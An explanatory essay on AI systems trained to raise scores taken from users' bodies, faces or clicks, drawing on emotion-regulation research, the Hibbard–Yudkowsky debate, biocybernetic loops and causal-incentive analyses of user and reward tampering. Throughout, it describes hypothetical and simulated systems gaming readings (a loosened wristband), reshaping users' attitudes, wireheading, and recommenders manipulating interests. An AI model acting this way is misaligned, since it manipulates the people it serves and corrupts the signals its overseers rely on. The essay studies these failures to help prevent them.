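# AI Systems Rewarded for Their Users' Measured States, and the Incentive to Change the User

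## User states as an AI's objective, and the ways to improve them

Some AI systems learn from measurements of their users. The measurement may come from the body (heart rate, skin conductance, the electrical activity of the brain), from the face or voice, or from behaviour such as clicking an approval button. Designers turn it into a score and train the system to raise that score. The system can do so by improving the person's circumstances, by changing the person, or by manipulating the measurement. Researchers have argued since the early 2000s about when a machine would do either of the last two.

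For example, an AI office assistant might have access to its user's calendar, mail and headphones. The user wears a wristband, and software turns its signals into a stress score between 0 and 100. The company that sells the assistant trains it to keep this score low. On Tuesday the score is high because two deadlines fall on the same afternoon.

The assistant could change the user's situation by getting an extension from one client, so that she has a single deadline left and calms down. It could change her momentary state by playing slow music or leading her through a breathing exercise, but both deadlines would remain and the tension might return within the hour. It could change her lasting dispositions, meaning what she wants, believes or tends to feel. Months of small remarks might lead her to care less about deadlines or to turn down demanding work. Or it could change only the reading.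 If the software computes less stress when the strap is loose, suggesting that she loosen it would lower the number and leave her as tense as before.

A user state is what the user feels, wants or believes at a given time, and the reading is the number that software derives from the sensor. The company presumably cares about the user state, but it trains the assistant on the reading, and all four methods can lower the reading by the same twenty points.

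### How the assistant learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. For the office assistant, the reward could be 100 minus the stress reading. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each circumstance, and training consists of changing that rule.

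Engineers usually write such a task down as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state. For the assistant, the state therefore includes the calendar and the inbox, and it includes the user too: how tense she is at three o'clock, how much she minds delivering late. An action can move any of these, and the formalism treats a moved deadline and a moved attitude alike. (A real assistant never sees the whole state. It gets the reading and has to infer the rest.)

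The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts. Designers often replace a sharp cut-off with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and train the system to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps further on counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one. With γ = 0.99 it counts for about nine tenths. If each step is a working day, the first assistant gains next to nothing from reshaping its user's attitudes over several months, because the benefit arrives too late to count. For the second, the same project could be worth a good deal.

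### How people alter feelings

Psychologists had classified the ways of changing a feeling well before anyone built such an assistant. The most widely used scheme is the process model, which the Stanford psychologist James Gross set out in *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation* (1998). In this model, an emotion develops as a person encounters a situation, attends to some part of it, appraises what it means, and responds. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* gives the example of an employee whose boss criticises him. The employee focuses on the boss's angry eyes, thinks he is about to lose his job, flushes and apologises. The apology may soften the boss, which creates a new situation, and the sequence starts again.

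A person can intervene at any point as an emotion develops. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* lists five options for someone who dislikes being frightened at the cinema: pick a comedy (situation selection), mute the sound (situation modification), close one's eyes (attention), remember that it is only a film (reappraisal), or breathe deeply and force a smile (response modulation). Each of these strategies has a counterpart in the office.

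| Gross's strategy | What the assistant might do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Decline a meeting that usually goes badly | The situation |
| Situation modification | Get one deadline moved | The situation |
| Attention | Hide the inbox for an hour | The momentary state |
| Reappraisal | Point out that this client has accepted late work before | The momentary state, and lasting dispositions if the new view sticks |
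| Response modulation | Lead a breathing exercise | The momentary state |

Lasting dispositions have no row of their own because the model covers a single emotional episode, and people already have their dispositions when it begins. An AI would most likely change them through reappraisal. A user who hears once that the client is forgiving calms down for the afternoon, but if she hears it every week, she may stop believing that she has to meet deadlines. Whether that is good for her depends partly on whether the client really is forgiving. *Latent Structure and Profiles of Emotion Regulation* (2025) defines response modulation as changing either the experience of an emotion or its expression. A forced smile may change only the expression, so if the score comes from a camera, the smile may change the score without changing how the user feels.

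Gross's theory also holds that stepping in early takes less effort and works better than modulating the response at the end, according to *Emotionally Intelligent People Use More High-Engagement and Less Low-Engagement Processes*. This may not steer a machine towards fixing situations, because the theory describes a person's effort. Software can start a playlist with almost no effort, but it needs a client's agreement to move a deadline.

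People use these methods on each other all the time. *How to Improve Others' Emotions* (Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis, 2023) describes Tyler, who is overwhelmed by a new job and confides in a coworker, Rebecca. She could tell him that many people struggle at first, scold him for being negative at work, or suggest he see the job as a chance to learn, with mistakes allowed. She picks the last, and he feels better, though his workload hasn't changed.

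Rebecca is not unusual. In *Mapping Interpersonal Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life*, Tran, Greenaway and colleagues (2023) asked 171 people to describe their most significant social interaction each evening for a week. Participants had tried to influence someone else's emotions in 47 percent of those interactions, and 82 percent of them did so at least once. In a second study, which asked 239 people about their latest interaction several times a day, the share was 36 percent. The diary participants usually wanted to make the other person feel good, more often by adding pleasant feelings than by removing unpleasant ones. The samples were young, mostly female and partly made up of students, and people may not notice or admit every attempt. Even so, altering a feeling is an ordinary part of dealing with others and cannot be wrong in itself. But Rebecca presumably also cares whether Tyler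 copes with the job, while the assistant is rewarded only for the wristband's number.

### The dispute over machines that maximise happiness

The idea of rewarding machines for human feelings began as a safety proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard (2001) argued that laws could never restrain a machine far cleverer than people, because laws are ambiguous and the machine would look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines something like love instead. Relatively simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then hard-wire what they had learned into more complex machines as their source of reward. Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against maximising a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting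 unhappy people die, and he proposed adding predictions of future happiness, health and wealth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the design would be fatal. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes and answers his objections from a mailing list exchange. Yudkowsky objected that a euphoria drug would satisfy the objective, and so would vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. The drug alters the person, while the mannequins fool the detector, but Hibbard gave both objections the same answer. He wrote that an intelligent machine predicts the long-term effects of its actions, and that its model of the world would connect happiness with family, health, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with addiction. He also wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never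 occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used smiley faces in place of mannequins and asked whether a machine built to Hibbard's plan would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of them. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face. He also complained, in a message titled *Two draft papers* (2006), that Yudkowsky had attacked an outdated version of the plan. By 2004 Hibbard had proposed two learning processes that would run at the same time. One would keep relearning how to recognise humans and their happiness, with human agreement as its reward. The other would learn how to act, with recognised happiness as its reward.

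Yudkowsky (2006), in his answer under the same heading, saw no relevant difference. The machine may well be able to tell a drawing from a face, but the detector determines what earns reward. People trained the detector while the machine was too weak to make molecular smiley faces, so they never showed it one labelled as wrong. Yudkowsky (2008) gave an example in *Magical Categories*. Suppose the training examples are photographs of smiles, labelled positive, and of frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative. A concept of "smile" that includes molecular smiley faces fits those examples perfectly, and so does one that excludes them. This argument succeeds against the 2001 column, where the simple machines do the learning and their successors inherit the result. It is weaker against a detector that keeps learning from people, though Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would just manufacture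 things resembling people who say yes.

Better detection would not, however, stop an AI from drugging people to make them happy. *Magical Categories* grants Hibbard a perfect detector of human smiles, and the superintelligence then wires human faces into permanent smiles. If the detector picked out felt happiness instead, wiring faces would no longer work, but the drug still would. Robin Lee Powell raised this problem in June 2006, in a later exchange with Hibbard in the *Two draft papers* thread, arguing that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the machine should value long-term life satisfaction, which nobody would recognise in a person in that condition. Powell answered that the machine would then switch on the satisfaction centres, and thought the design lacked any concern for what people say they want.

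Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), a note of a few paragraphs, Hibbard conceded that the machine would get the most reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. This would change people's lasting dispositions, and better measurement can't prevent it, because the modified people really are satisfied. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), he proposed scoring each future by a person's present values, u_now, instead of the values the person will hold in that future, u_later. The machine can raise u_later(future) by making the later values easier to please, but this doesn't raise u_now(future), because nothing the machine does from now on can change what the person valued at the start. Hibbard also fixed the list of people whose values count, so that the machine could not gain by creating new people with modest wants. To guard against a machine that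 tampers with its own observations, he proposed scoring the state of the world as the machine models it instead of the raw observations.

The best-known version of these worries comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined in *Superintelligence* (2014) an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the AI can use only decent methods, such as answering questions helpfully, showing a delightful personality and making money. The sponsor grows more pleased as the AI grows more capable, until the AI works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. Its earlier good conduct was weak evidence of how it would behave later. Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves what its designers specified by a method they would have forbidden. In another of his examples,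 an AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that an AI this clever would know what its designers meant but would still pursue the smile because that is its goal.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, is more hopeful. Petersen thinks a superintelligence would have to learn any complex goal by reasoning about it, which gives ethical reasoning a chance to shape the goal. He also suggests in passing that reward signals arriving by several routes may be harder to cheat than one. For the office assistant, using several signals would help with the loose strap, because a questionnaire at the end of the day would still show the stress. It would do little about a user who has stopped caring about deadlines, because every instrument would measure her as calm.

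### The question in three parts

The office assistant can send messages, play music and rearrange a calendar, roughly as a colleague could, but it cannot implant electrodes. Whether it will use these abilities to influence its user depends on its objective, the alternatives available to it and its training, which should be considered separately.

Moving a deadline also changes how the user feels, so "changing the user" has to mean altering her feelings or dispositions without changing the circumstances that caused the stress. V(π) denotes the expected total discounted reward under a policy π.

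1. Does the objective reward changing the user? It does if some policy that changes her has a higher V than doing nothing.
2. Does changing her pay more than the alternatives? It does if the best policy that changes her has a higher V than the best policy that leaves her as she is and works only on the situation or the reading.
3. Does a learning system find such a policy? It does if training, with the data and the trial and error actually available, ends there.

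Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about the objective and assumed a machine able to find whatever the objective rewarded. With an ordinary assistant, the behavior the objective rewards most can differ from the behavior the assistant learns. Calming talk may bring some reward, but less than moving a deadline would if the assistant has the authority to move it. Gradually weakening the user's conscientiousness may bring more reward than either, but an assistant that never made remarks to that effect during training has no experience from which to learn how much reward they bring.

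## How body and face signals become a reward

The wristband in the office example measures a pulse. To turn that pulse into a reward, engineers have to decide which part of the signal to keep, what state it stands for, and what the system should do when that state changes. Researchers who connect computers to the body call the resulting circuit a biocybernetic loop.

### Closing the loop

Jacucci, Fairclough and Solovey (2015), in *Physiological Computing*, divide the loop into three stages: collecting data, analysing it, and translating the result into a command. In the office assistant, for example, an optical sensor might record the user's pulse. Software discards the readings taken while her arm was moving, measures the intervals between the remaining heartbeats, and converts them into a stress score of 70. It compares this with the designers' target of 40 and holds back her new mail.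 Ten minutes later it measures her stress again to check whether the score has fallen.

Such a system needs four things, according to Jacucci and colleagues: a bodily measure that researchers have validated against the psychological state, sensors that work outside the laboratory, real-time analysis, and a coherent response. Only the first concerns whether the score measures the state it is named for, and a feedback loop can run without it. If a score of 70 reflects three cups of coffee instead of that state, the software will still act to lower it to 40.

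NASA researchers built an early loop to deal with a problem in automated cockpits. People who only monitor a machine lose track of what it is doing and react slowly when something goes wrong. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, had people do a tracking task on a computer while electrodes on the scalp recorded their EEG, the electrical activity of the brain. Software computed an engagement index from the strength of the signal in three frequency bands:

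engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta waves, the fastest of the three at roughly 13 to 22 cycles per second, tend to strengthen as people become more alert. Theta waves, at 4 to 8 cycles, tend to strengthen as attention drifts. Alpha waves fall between the two in frequency.

The computer handed the tracking task to the person when the index fell, so that they had to concentrate, and took it back when the index rose. This negative feedback should keep engagement near the middle, with frequent switching between manual and automatic control. The researchers also reversed the rule, giving people the task when their index rose and taking it away when it fell. That should push engagement to one extreme or the other and produce long, uneven stretches in each mode. Pope and colleagues compared four formulas for the index by how clearly they produced these two patterns, and the ratio above did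 best.

Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with 36 students because the original had used only six people. The software updated the index every two seconds. With this formula, negative feedback again produced more switching. Across all the formulas, average tracking error was also slightly lower under negative feedback (11.07) than under positive feedback (12.03), but technical problems limited the performance data to 18 of the students.

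The ratio was therefore chosen because a feedback loop could control it. This is some evidence that it tracks engagement, since taking over a task should make people concentrate, but the selection did not depend on asking anyone how engaged they felt. Researchers still use the ratio. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), a study of people working with a language model, treats higher values of it as greater engagement and alertness.

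NASA's loop could raise the index only by changing the person's situation by giving them something to do.

### Learning which actions work

An office assistant would have many more options, and it could learn which ones work on its user. Fairclough, in *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis*, distinguishes two levels of adaptation. In first-order adaptation, the system detects frustration, offers help and stops there. In second-order adaptation, it then measures whether the help worked. If the user is still frustrated, it tries calming music and measures again. Over time it assigns a value to each possible response and picks the high-value ones more often for that user. At first it will seem erratic, because it has no data on her. Later its responses fit her better, but it has to keep revising them over the years as she ages, gains skill or gets used to them.

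A simple version of this bookkeeping would be

V(a) ← V(a) + η(d − V(a))

where a is a response such as playing music, V(a) is its current value, d is the number of points by which the stress score fell afterwards, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly new experience replaces old. Everything the assistant learns about its user comes through d, and d is only the difference between two readings. If loosening the strap lowers the score by 20 points and music lowers it by 10, the assistant will come to prefer the strap.

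The delay before the second reading also affects what the assistant learns. If the assistant checks after five minutes, music has had time to work, but a client it asked for an extension has probably not answered, so the request gets a value near zero. A check at the end of the day would better capture the request's effect, but many other things will have changed the score by then.

Fairclough calls a system of this kind a machine with an agenda. Its designers have to define a state to bring about or avoid, and its users have to give up some control for it to work. The agenda may not be the user's. In Fairclough's example, a loop that raises productivity could benefit a company's board but harm its employees. Even a game designed only to keep its players engaged could leave them short of sleep.

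Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, proposed in the 1960s that a person should regularly correct a learning machine whose actions were drifting away from what people value. Fairclough suggests that continuous signals from the body could provide this correction if they are sensitive and reliable enough, and mentions doubts about whether they are. But the correction would then come from the same reading that the machine is learning to change, so an assistant that had discovered the loose strap would receive only approval.

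### Three uses of a reading

How much a system can gain by changing a reading depends on how its designers use the reading. They may use it only as information. For example, one project that Jacucci and colleagues introduce uses brain imaging to deliver notifications when the user has attention to spare. If the office assistant used the stress score only to decide when to notify its user, and its reward were the number of messages she answers on time, a lower score would earn it nothing in itself. Her state could still affect that reward, because the assistant would gain if she answered messages compulsively, whether or not it could measure her pulse.

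The reward can also depend on how close a reading is to a target. For example, it might be −(m − 40)², where m is the user's stress score, which is highest at 40 and falls on either side. On a day when she is at 40 anyway, the assistant does best by leaving her alone. On other days, a target can make the assistant oddly intrusive. If she is at 75 because her father is in hospital, the assistant earns more reward by calming her down, and if she is at 15 because it is Friday afternoon, it earns more by raising her stress.

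Or the designers may want the reading pushed as far as it will go, as with the reward of 100 minus the score. The assistant then gains from every drop in the score, down to zero. Clearing the user's calendar might lower her score from 70 to 30. Ordinary life would probably keep it from falling much further, so the assistant could earn most of the last 30 points only by changing the user herself or tampering with the wristband.

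An objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that is optimal for it changes the user, compared with the system doing nothing. A reading that serves only as information does not create one, though the reward may. A target creates one only if she would otherwise miss it and a change in her circumstances cannot bring her there. A quantity to maximise creates one much more readily, because circumstances seldom supply the last few points. (An assistant that could bring the score to zero by loosening the strap would have no need to change her, but this is hardly reassuring.)

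McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, show what can happen when a bodily reading becomes the thing to maximise. They recorded the pulse of four people who each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes. Under stress the body diverts blood away from the fingers and the pulse there gets weaker, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse from the driver's view of the maze. A second system then learned to drive with the reward

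λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse strength

where λ sets how much the task counts. With λ at about 0.25, it learned faster than with the task reward alone. When the task counted for very little, it avoided collisions by hardly moving. No human driver took part at this stage, so the system could not have earned anything by changing one. The office equivalent of the stationary car would be an assistant that keeps its user calm by turning down all her work.

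### Brain signals as feedback

An error-related potential is a brief change in the EEG that occurs when a person sees something go wrong. People produce it without trying, so it appeals to researchers who want feedback on a robot without having someone press a button after every move. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a neural network to estimate, from two seconds of EEG, the probability p that the person had just seen an error. The reward combined 1 − p with ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. The task was for a simulated robot arm to pick up a can on a cluttered table and carry it to a goal.

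In the last third of training, the arm trained with EEG succeeded in 39 percent of its attempts. An arm that learned from the task rewards and penalties alone never succeeded in that period, and one with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54 percent. Kim describes the results with EEG and with the hand-written reward as comparable, which is generous given the 15-point gap, although success varied so much that the size of the gap is uncertain. The EEG decoder was right 70 to 90 percent of the time for most people.

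Researchers have not settled how far to trust such a signal. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used a reward of 0.5 − p, which is zero when the decoder's output is inconclusive, and multiplied it by a weight. Without EEG, the robot arm succeeded in 22 percent of attempts. A weight of 0.3 raised this to 37 percent, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 14 percent and made the arm overcautious, with the fewest collisions of any version. In Kim's thesis, the highest weight, 0.7, had worked best. The two set-ups differ in the reward formula and the length of training, so engineers probably have to find the right weight for each system.

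Neither arm could have influenced anybody, because the software trained it by replaying EEG recordings of twelve people who had watched another robot. The experiments show that a noisy brain signal can help to train a robot, but they did not test what a robot would learn from a live person whose reactions it could change. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) also relies on a fixed set of recordings, of blood flow in the brain. It mentions earlier work in which a decoded "happy" counted as positive reward and a decoded "sad" as negative.

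Even with a live person, a robot would have less to gain from changing someone's error potentials than from changing their mood. Kim's software analyzes the two seconds around a single event and filters out signals slower than one cycle per second, so a mood shift over the past month has little direct effect on the result. The reward also arrives just after the action that caused it, so the learning system can credit that action rather than one from days earlier.

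*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a similar brain response grew with how much an event violated the person's expectations. Someone who repeatedly sees a robot pass too close to the glassware may come to expect it and stop reacting. The system would then treat the lack of a reaction as approval, when the person has merely got used to the habit.

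When the reward is a mood score summed over weeks, an assistant can gain much more from a lasting change in the user than from a brief one. Suppose music lowers the user's stress score by 20 points for one hour of an eight-hour day. The day's average falls by 2.5 points, and the assistant has to start again the next day. A change in attitude that lowers each day's average by 5 points adds up to 500 points over 100 working days. But so many things affect a score over several weeks that the assistant would need a great deal of experience to learn which of its remarks caused the change.

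Brain signals can also direct a system that isn't learning. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, built one for people who cannot easily speak or type, such as some people with the motor neurone disease ALS. Ten healthy volunteers each judged 130 AI-generated images as satisfactory or unsatisfactory while a 64-electrode cap recorded their EEG. The best decoder predicted these judgments correctly 80.68 percent of the time, after the researchers had removed trials in which people contradicted themselves. In use, a person looks at a new image and the decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system stops. Otherwise, a language model compares the image with the original request and rewrites the prompt, and the image generator produces a new image.

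With OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, users were satisfied with 65 percent of the first images and 92 percent of the final ones. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model, the share rose from 3 to 28 percent. But Zhang and colleagues compare the final image only with the first. The language model can detect flaws in a picture without EEG, so an interface that made a few more attempts without it might have done about as well.

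No part of this interface is trained on the decoder's reading, so no part can learn to change it. But a loop that runs until a reading passes a threshold will sometimes stop by chance. If the decoder classifies dissatisfaction as satisfaction one time in five, and its errors are independent, the loop has a 67 percent chance of stopping within five images even if the person dislikes all of them.

### What the readings miss

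In two studies, the stress scores of Garmin watches were poor measures of how stressed people felt. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between ecological momentary assessment and passive sensor data*, had 781 students wear a Garmin watch for three months and compared its readings with the students' own reports of how they felt. Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, called the correlation for stress "basically zero", as Android Authority reported, though the watches did better on sleep. Fried's own watch had recorded him as stressed while he was exercising at the gym and while he was catching up with an old friend at a wedding. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), Garmin's score predicted felt stress only marginally, but plain heart rate did better.

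People's own reports are imperfect too, since someone can be upset without noticing it or finding words for it, but bodily signals are no better a standard. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) cites statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments that found no set of bodily changes that reliably goes with a particular emotion. When people are angry, the electrical conductance of their skin can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in various other emotions.

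Because the same signal can come from many different states, an assistant can lower the stress score without relieving any stress. If exercise and happy excitement both raise the score, the assistant could lower it by recommending the lift over the stairs and steering its user away from lunch with friends. She would probably be worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

Facial expressions are also weak evidence of emotion. Barrett and colleagues describe an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which tested whether people scowl when angry, smile when happy and so on. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measured emotion was .31, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 produced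 the kind of smile that psychologists have associated with real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time. Programs that label facial movements add further errors. They agreed with human experts more than 90 percent of the time on well-lit frontal photographs, but less than 83 percent on everyday images in a 2017 competition.

Other studies disagree about how much a face can show about emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined 13 kinds of emotion and found moderately consistent facial expressions only for fear, happiness and surprise. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences. Faces clearly carry some information about emotion,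 and a system can learn from a reward that is right somewhat more often than it is wrong.

The weak correlation between expression and feeling becomes a problem when the system gets good at raising its reward, because there are many ways to produce the expression without the feeling. If people smile mainly at other people, as the judo fighters did, an assistant rewarded for each smile could increase its reward by filling its user's day with video calls, even if the calls didn't make the user happier.

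Decoders also tend to be less reliable on tasks they weren't trained on. Mihić Zidar and colleagues tested this with four people, two for each of two decoders, who did a simple calibration task and then talked with an AI. The workload decoder, calibrated on mental arithmetic, was right 68 percent of the time for one person and 81 percent for the other. During a spoken spelling contest, its output rose as the words got harder, but the trend was statistically clear for only one of the two people.

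The agreement decoder did less well. Its two users had watched a cursor jump around a grid and silently judged whether each jump brought it closer to a target, and the decoder classified their judgements correctly 64 to 67 percent of the time. When Mihić Zidar and colleagues ran it continuously, its output fluctuated constantly instead of responding to particular events, even on the recordings from the grid task. They did not go on to analyse the conversations statistically.

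A conversational AI that learned to maximise this output would be rewarded for anything that raised it, which might be agreement, surprise, a change of posture or the rhythm of the AI's own speech. Until someone works out what the fluctuations mean, nobody could tell from the score which of these the AI had learned to produce.

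## The causal structure that gives a system reason to change its user

The office assistant earns the same reward whether it gets a deadline moved or persuades its user to loosen her wristband. Its designers could look for this kind of problem before building the assistant by drawing a diagram of everything between its actions and its reward, with an arrow wherever one thing can affect another. The diagram shows which things the assistant might gain by changing, whatever learning method the designers use.

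### Drawing a decision

Researchers call such a drawing a causal influence diagram. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses three kinds of node. A square is a decision that the system makes. A diamond is a utility, the quantity the system tries to maximise, which for a learning system is its reward. A circle is a chance node and can stand for anything else, such as the weather or a user's mood. A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means one thing can affect another, while a dotted arrow from a node into a square means the system has that node's information when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a new node at each time step.

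A system has reason to control something only if it can affect that thing and gains by doing so. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, illustrate this with a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so she has reason to influence attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but she has no reason to try to control it through this decision, because the decision doesn't affect who is ill. An earlier definition didn't require the ability to affect the thing, so it gave a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if the program had no way to do so.

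Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call the combination of ability and usefulness an instrumental control incentive. Suppose a recommender shows a user some posts, D. The posts affect her opinions, O, and both affect the number of clicks, U, which is the reward. Let O_d be the opinions she would have held after seeing some other posts, d. There is an instrumental control incentive on her opinions if, for every optimal policy, some choice of d gives

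E[U with posts D and opinions O_d] ≠ E[U with posts D and opinions O]

where E is the expected value given what the system knows when it decides. The left-hand side describes someone who sees one set of posts but holds the opinions that another set would have produced. Nobody like that exists, but the comparison isolates what the system gains by way of her opinions.

Suppose the best policy shows a user angry political posts and gets six clicks for every ten posts. If the same posts would get only four clicks had she held the opinions she would have after seeing gardening posts instead, then two of the six clicks depend on how the angry posts affected her opinions. If she would click six times either way, the effect on her opinions adds no clicks, so the system has no incentive to change them.

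A causal diagram can rule out an incentive without these numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. If such a path exists, some set of numbers would produce an incentive, but the real numbers may not. Diagrams can therefore show that an incentive is absent but not that it is present, as the paper on reward tampering points out. They also can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and drawing one correctly requires knowing which variables affect which others.

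### The recommender's hidden variable

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew a diagram of this kind for software that recommends news articles. They began with the problem as engineers usually describe it. The state is a record of the user's recent behaviour, such as how many articles in each category she clicked on in the past hour, six hours and day. The action is the next article, and the reward depends on how the record changes, which shows whether she clicked. In this version every path from a recommendation to a reward runs through the record alone:

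article → next record → reward

Designers have no reason to object to that path, because they want the system to bring about records full of clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then introduce two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined the platform. Both have seen the same three articles about politics at their university and clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for them, so the simple diagram gives them the same chance of clicking on an article about federal politics, even though Alice is more likely to click.

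The diagram needs another variable, for interests that the record doesn't capture. Kasirzadeh and Evans add one at each time step and draw an arrow from it to the next record, because interests affect clicks. They also draw an arrow from each article to the user's later interests, because what people read can change what interests them. They do not model how this happens, and the diagram doesn't require it. The two arrows create a path that wasn't there before:

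article → later interests → later record → later reward

The diagram now allows an instrumental control incentive on the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that engineers could easily remove it by redesigning the record, because people with the same history will still differ in ways that affect what they click next.

They use the term user tampering for a recommender's manipulating its user's opinions to get more engagement in the long run, and they give it two definitions. User tampering is learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some time step. This takes more than a path, because the recommender must be able to change the interests in a way that raises its expected reward. A trained recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the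 same training in a world where articles had no effect on later interests. If π is the policy it learned and π′ is the policy it would have learned in that other world, the condition is

π(s) ≠ π′(s) for some state s

Suppose that after both kinds of training the recommender knows that Alice likes left-wing articles. Under π′ it simply shows her those. If under π it first shows her a run of right-wing articles, because they will annoy her into clicking more on the left-wing ones later, it exploits user tampering. (Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on simulated users that learned to do much the same.)

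Tampering can be worthwhile without any system having discovered it, so it is useful to distinguish learnability, which depends on the objective and the user, from exploitation, which depends on what a particular system has learned. The test for exploitation is hard to apply with real readers, because nobody can delete the arrow from articles to interests and train the system again, as a programmer can in a simulation. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so a difference in one state is weak evidence unless it recurs.

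The test also doesn't separate harmful influence from harmless influence. A recommender might learn to hold back sensational headlines because they put people off news altogether. It would then differ from π′, which has no incentive to avoid that effect, and so it would count as exploiting user tampering even though its influence is harmless.

### Tampering with the user or with the reward

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues lean towards the view that a recommender that changes its user has tampered with its reward function, since the user's reaction decides how much reward it gets. They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to generate more likes. If this is true, and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content, they say, the algorithms are already tampering with their reward process. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree,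 and the disagreement affects which remedies will work.

In an example from the reward tampering paper, a simulated machine pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is

w₁ × diamonds in the goal area + w₂ × rocks in the goal area

where each weight is either 1 or −1. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and rocks kept out, so w₁ should be 1 and w₂ should be −1. By mistake, the machine starts with these weights the wrong way round. Visiting the user's square corrects them, but the machine can also flip a weight itself by standing on a particular square. An optimal machine sets both weights to 1 and collects everything. It hasn't made the rocks any more useful to anyone, only changed what its program pays for them.

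When a recommender changes its user, it doesn't change the program. A click earns the same reward as before, but the user is more likely to click. In a Markov decision process, the transition function gives the probability of moving from one state to another, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call this transition tampering. They also point out that the machine on the grid cannot alter which pair of weights is correct, whereas a reader's interests change with what she reads.

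The distinction depends partly on the modeller. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify reward function tampering in an ordinary Markov decision process without first deciding which part of the world is the reward function. If the office assistant's designers treat its user's judgement as the reward function and an approval button as her way of reporting it, then changing her judgement is reward tampering. The arrows in the causal diagram are a better guide than the label "reward tampering", because each remedy works only if certain arrows are missing.

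Everitt and colleagues describe several remedies. A system can judge future events by its present reward function, while planning for the possibility that its later versions will have a different one. It can try to learn what the user really wants and treat everything she tells it as evidence. Or it can use the reward function she would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The safety argument for each remedy assumes that what the user wants has no direct effect on what happens next. This is reasonable on the grid, where a rock's position doesn't depend on what the user thinks of rocks. It fails for a recommender, because the user's interests affect her clicks and the clicks make up the state. Without that effect, the recommender would have nothing to learn from, so Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that these remedies do not carry over.

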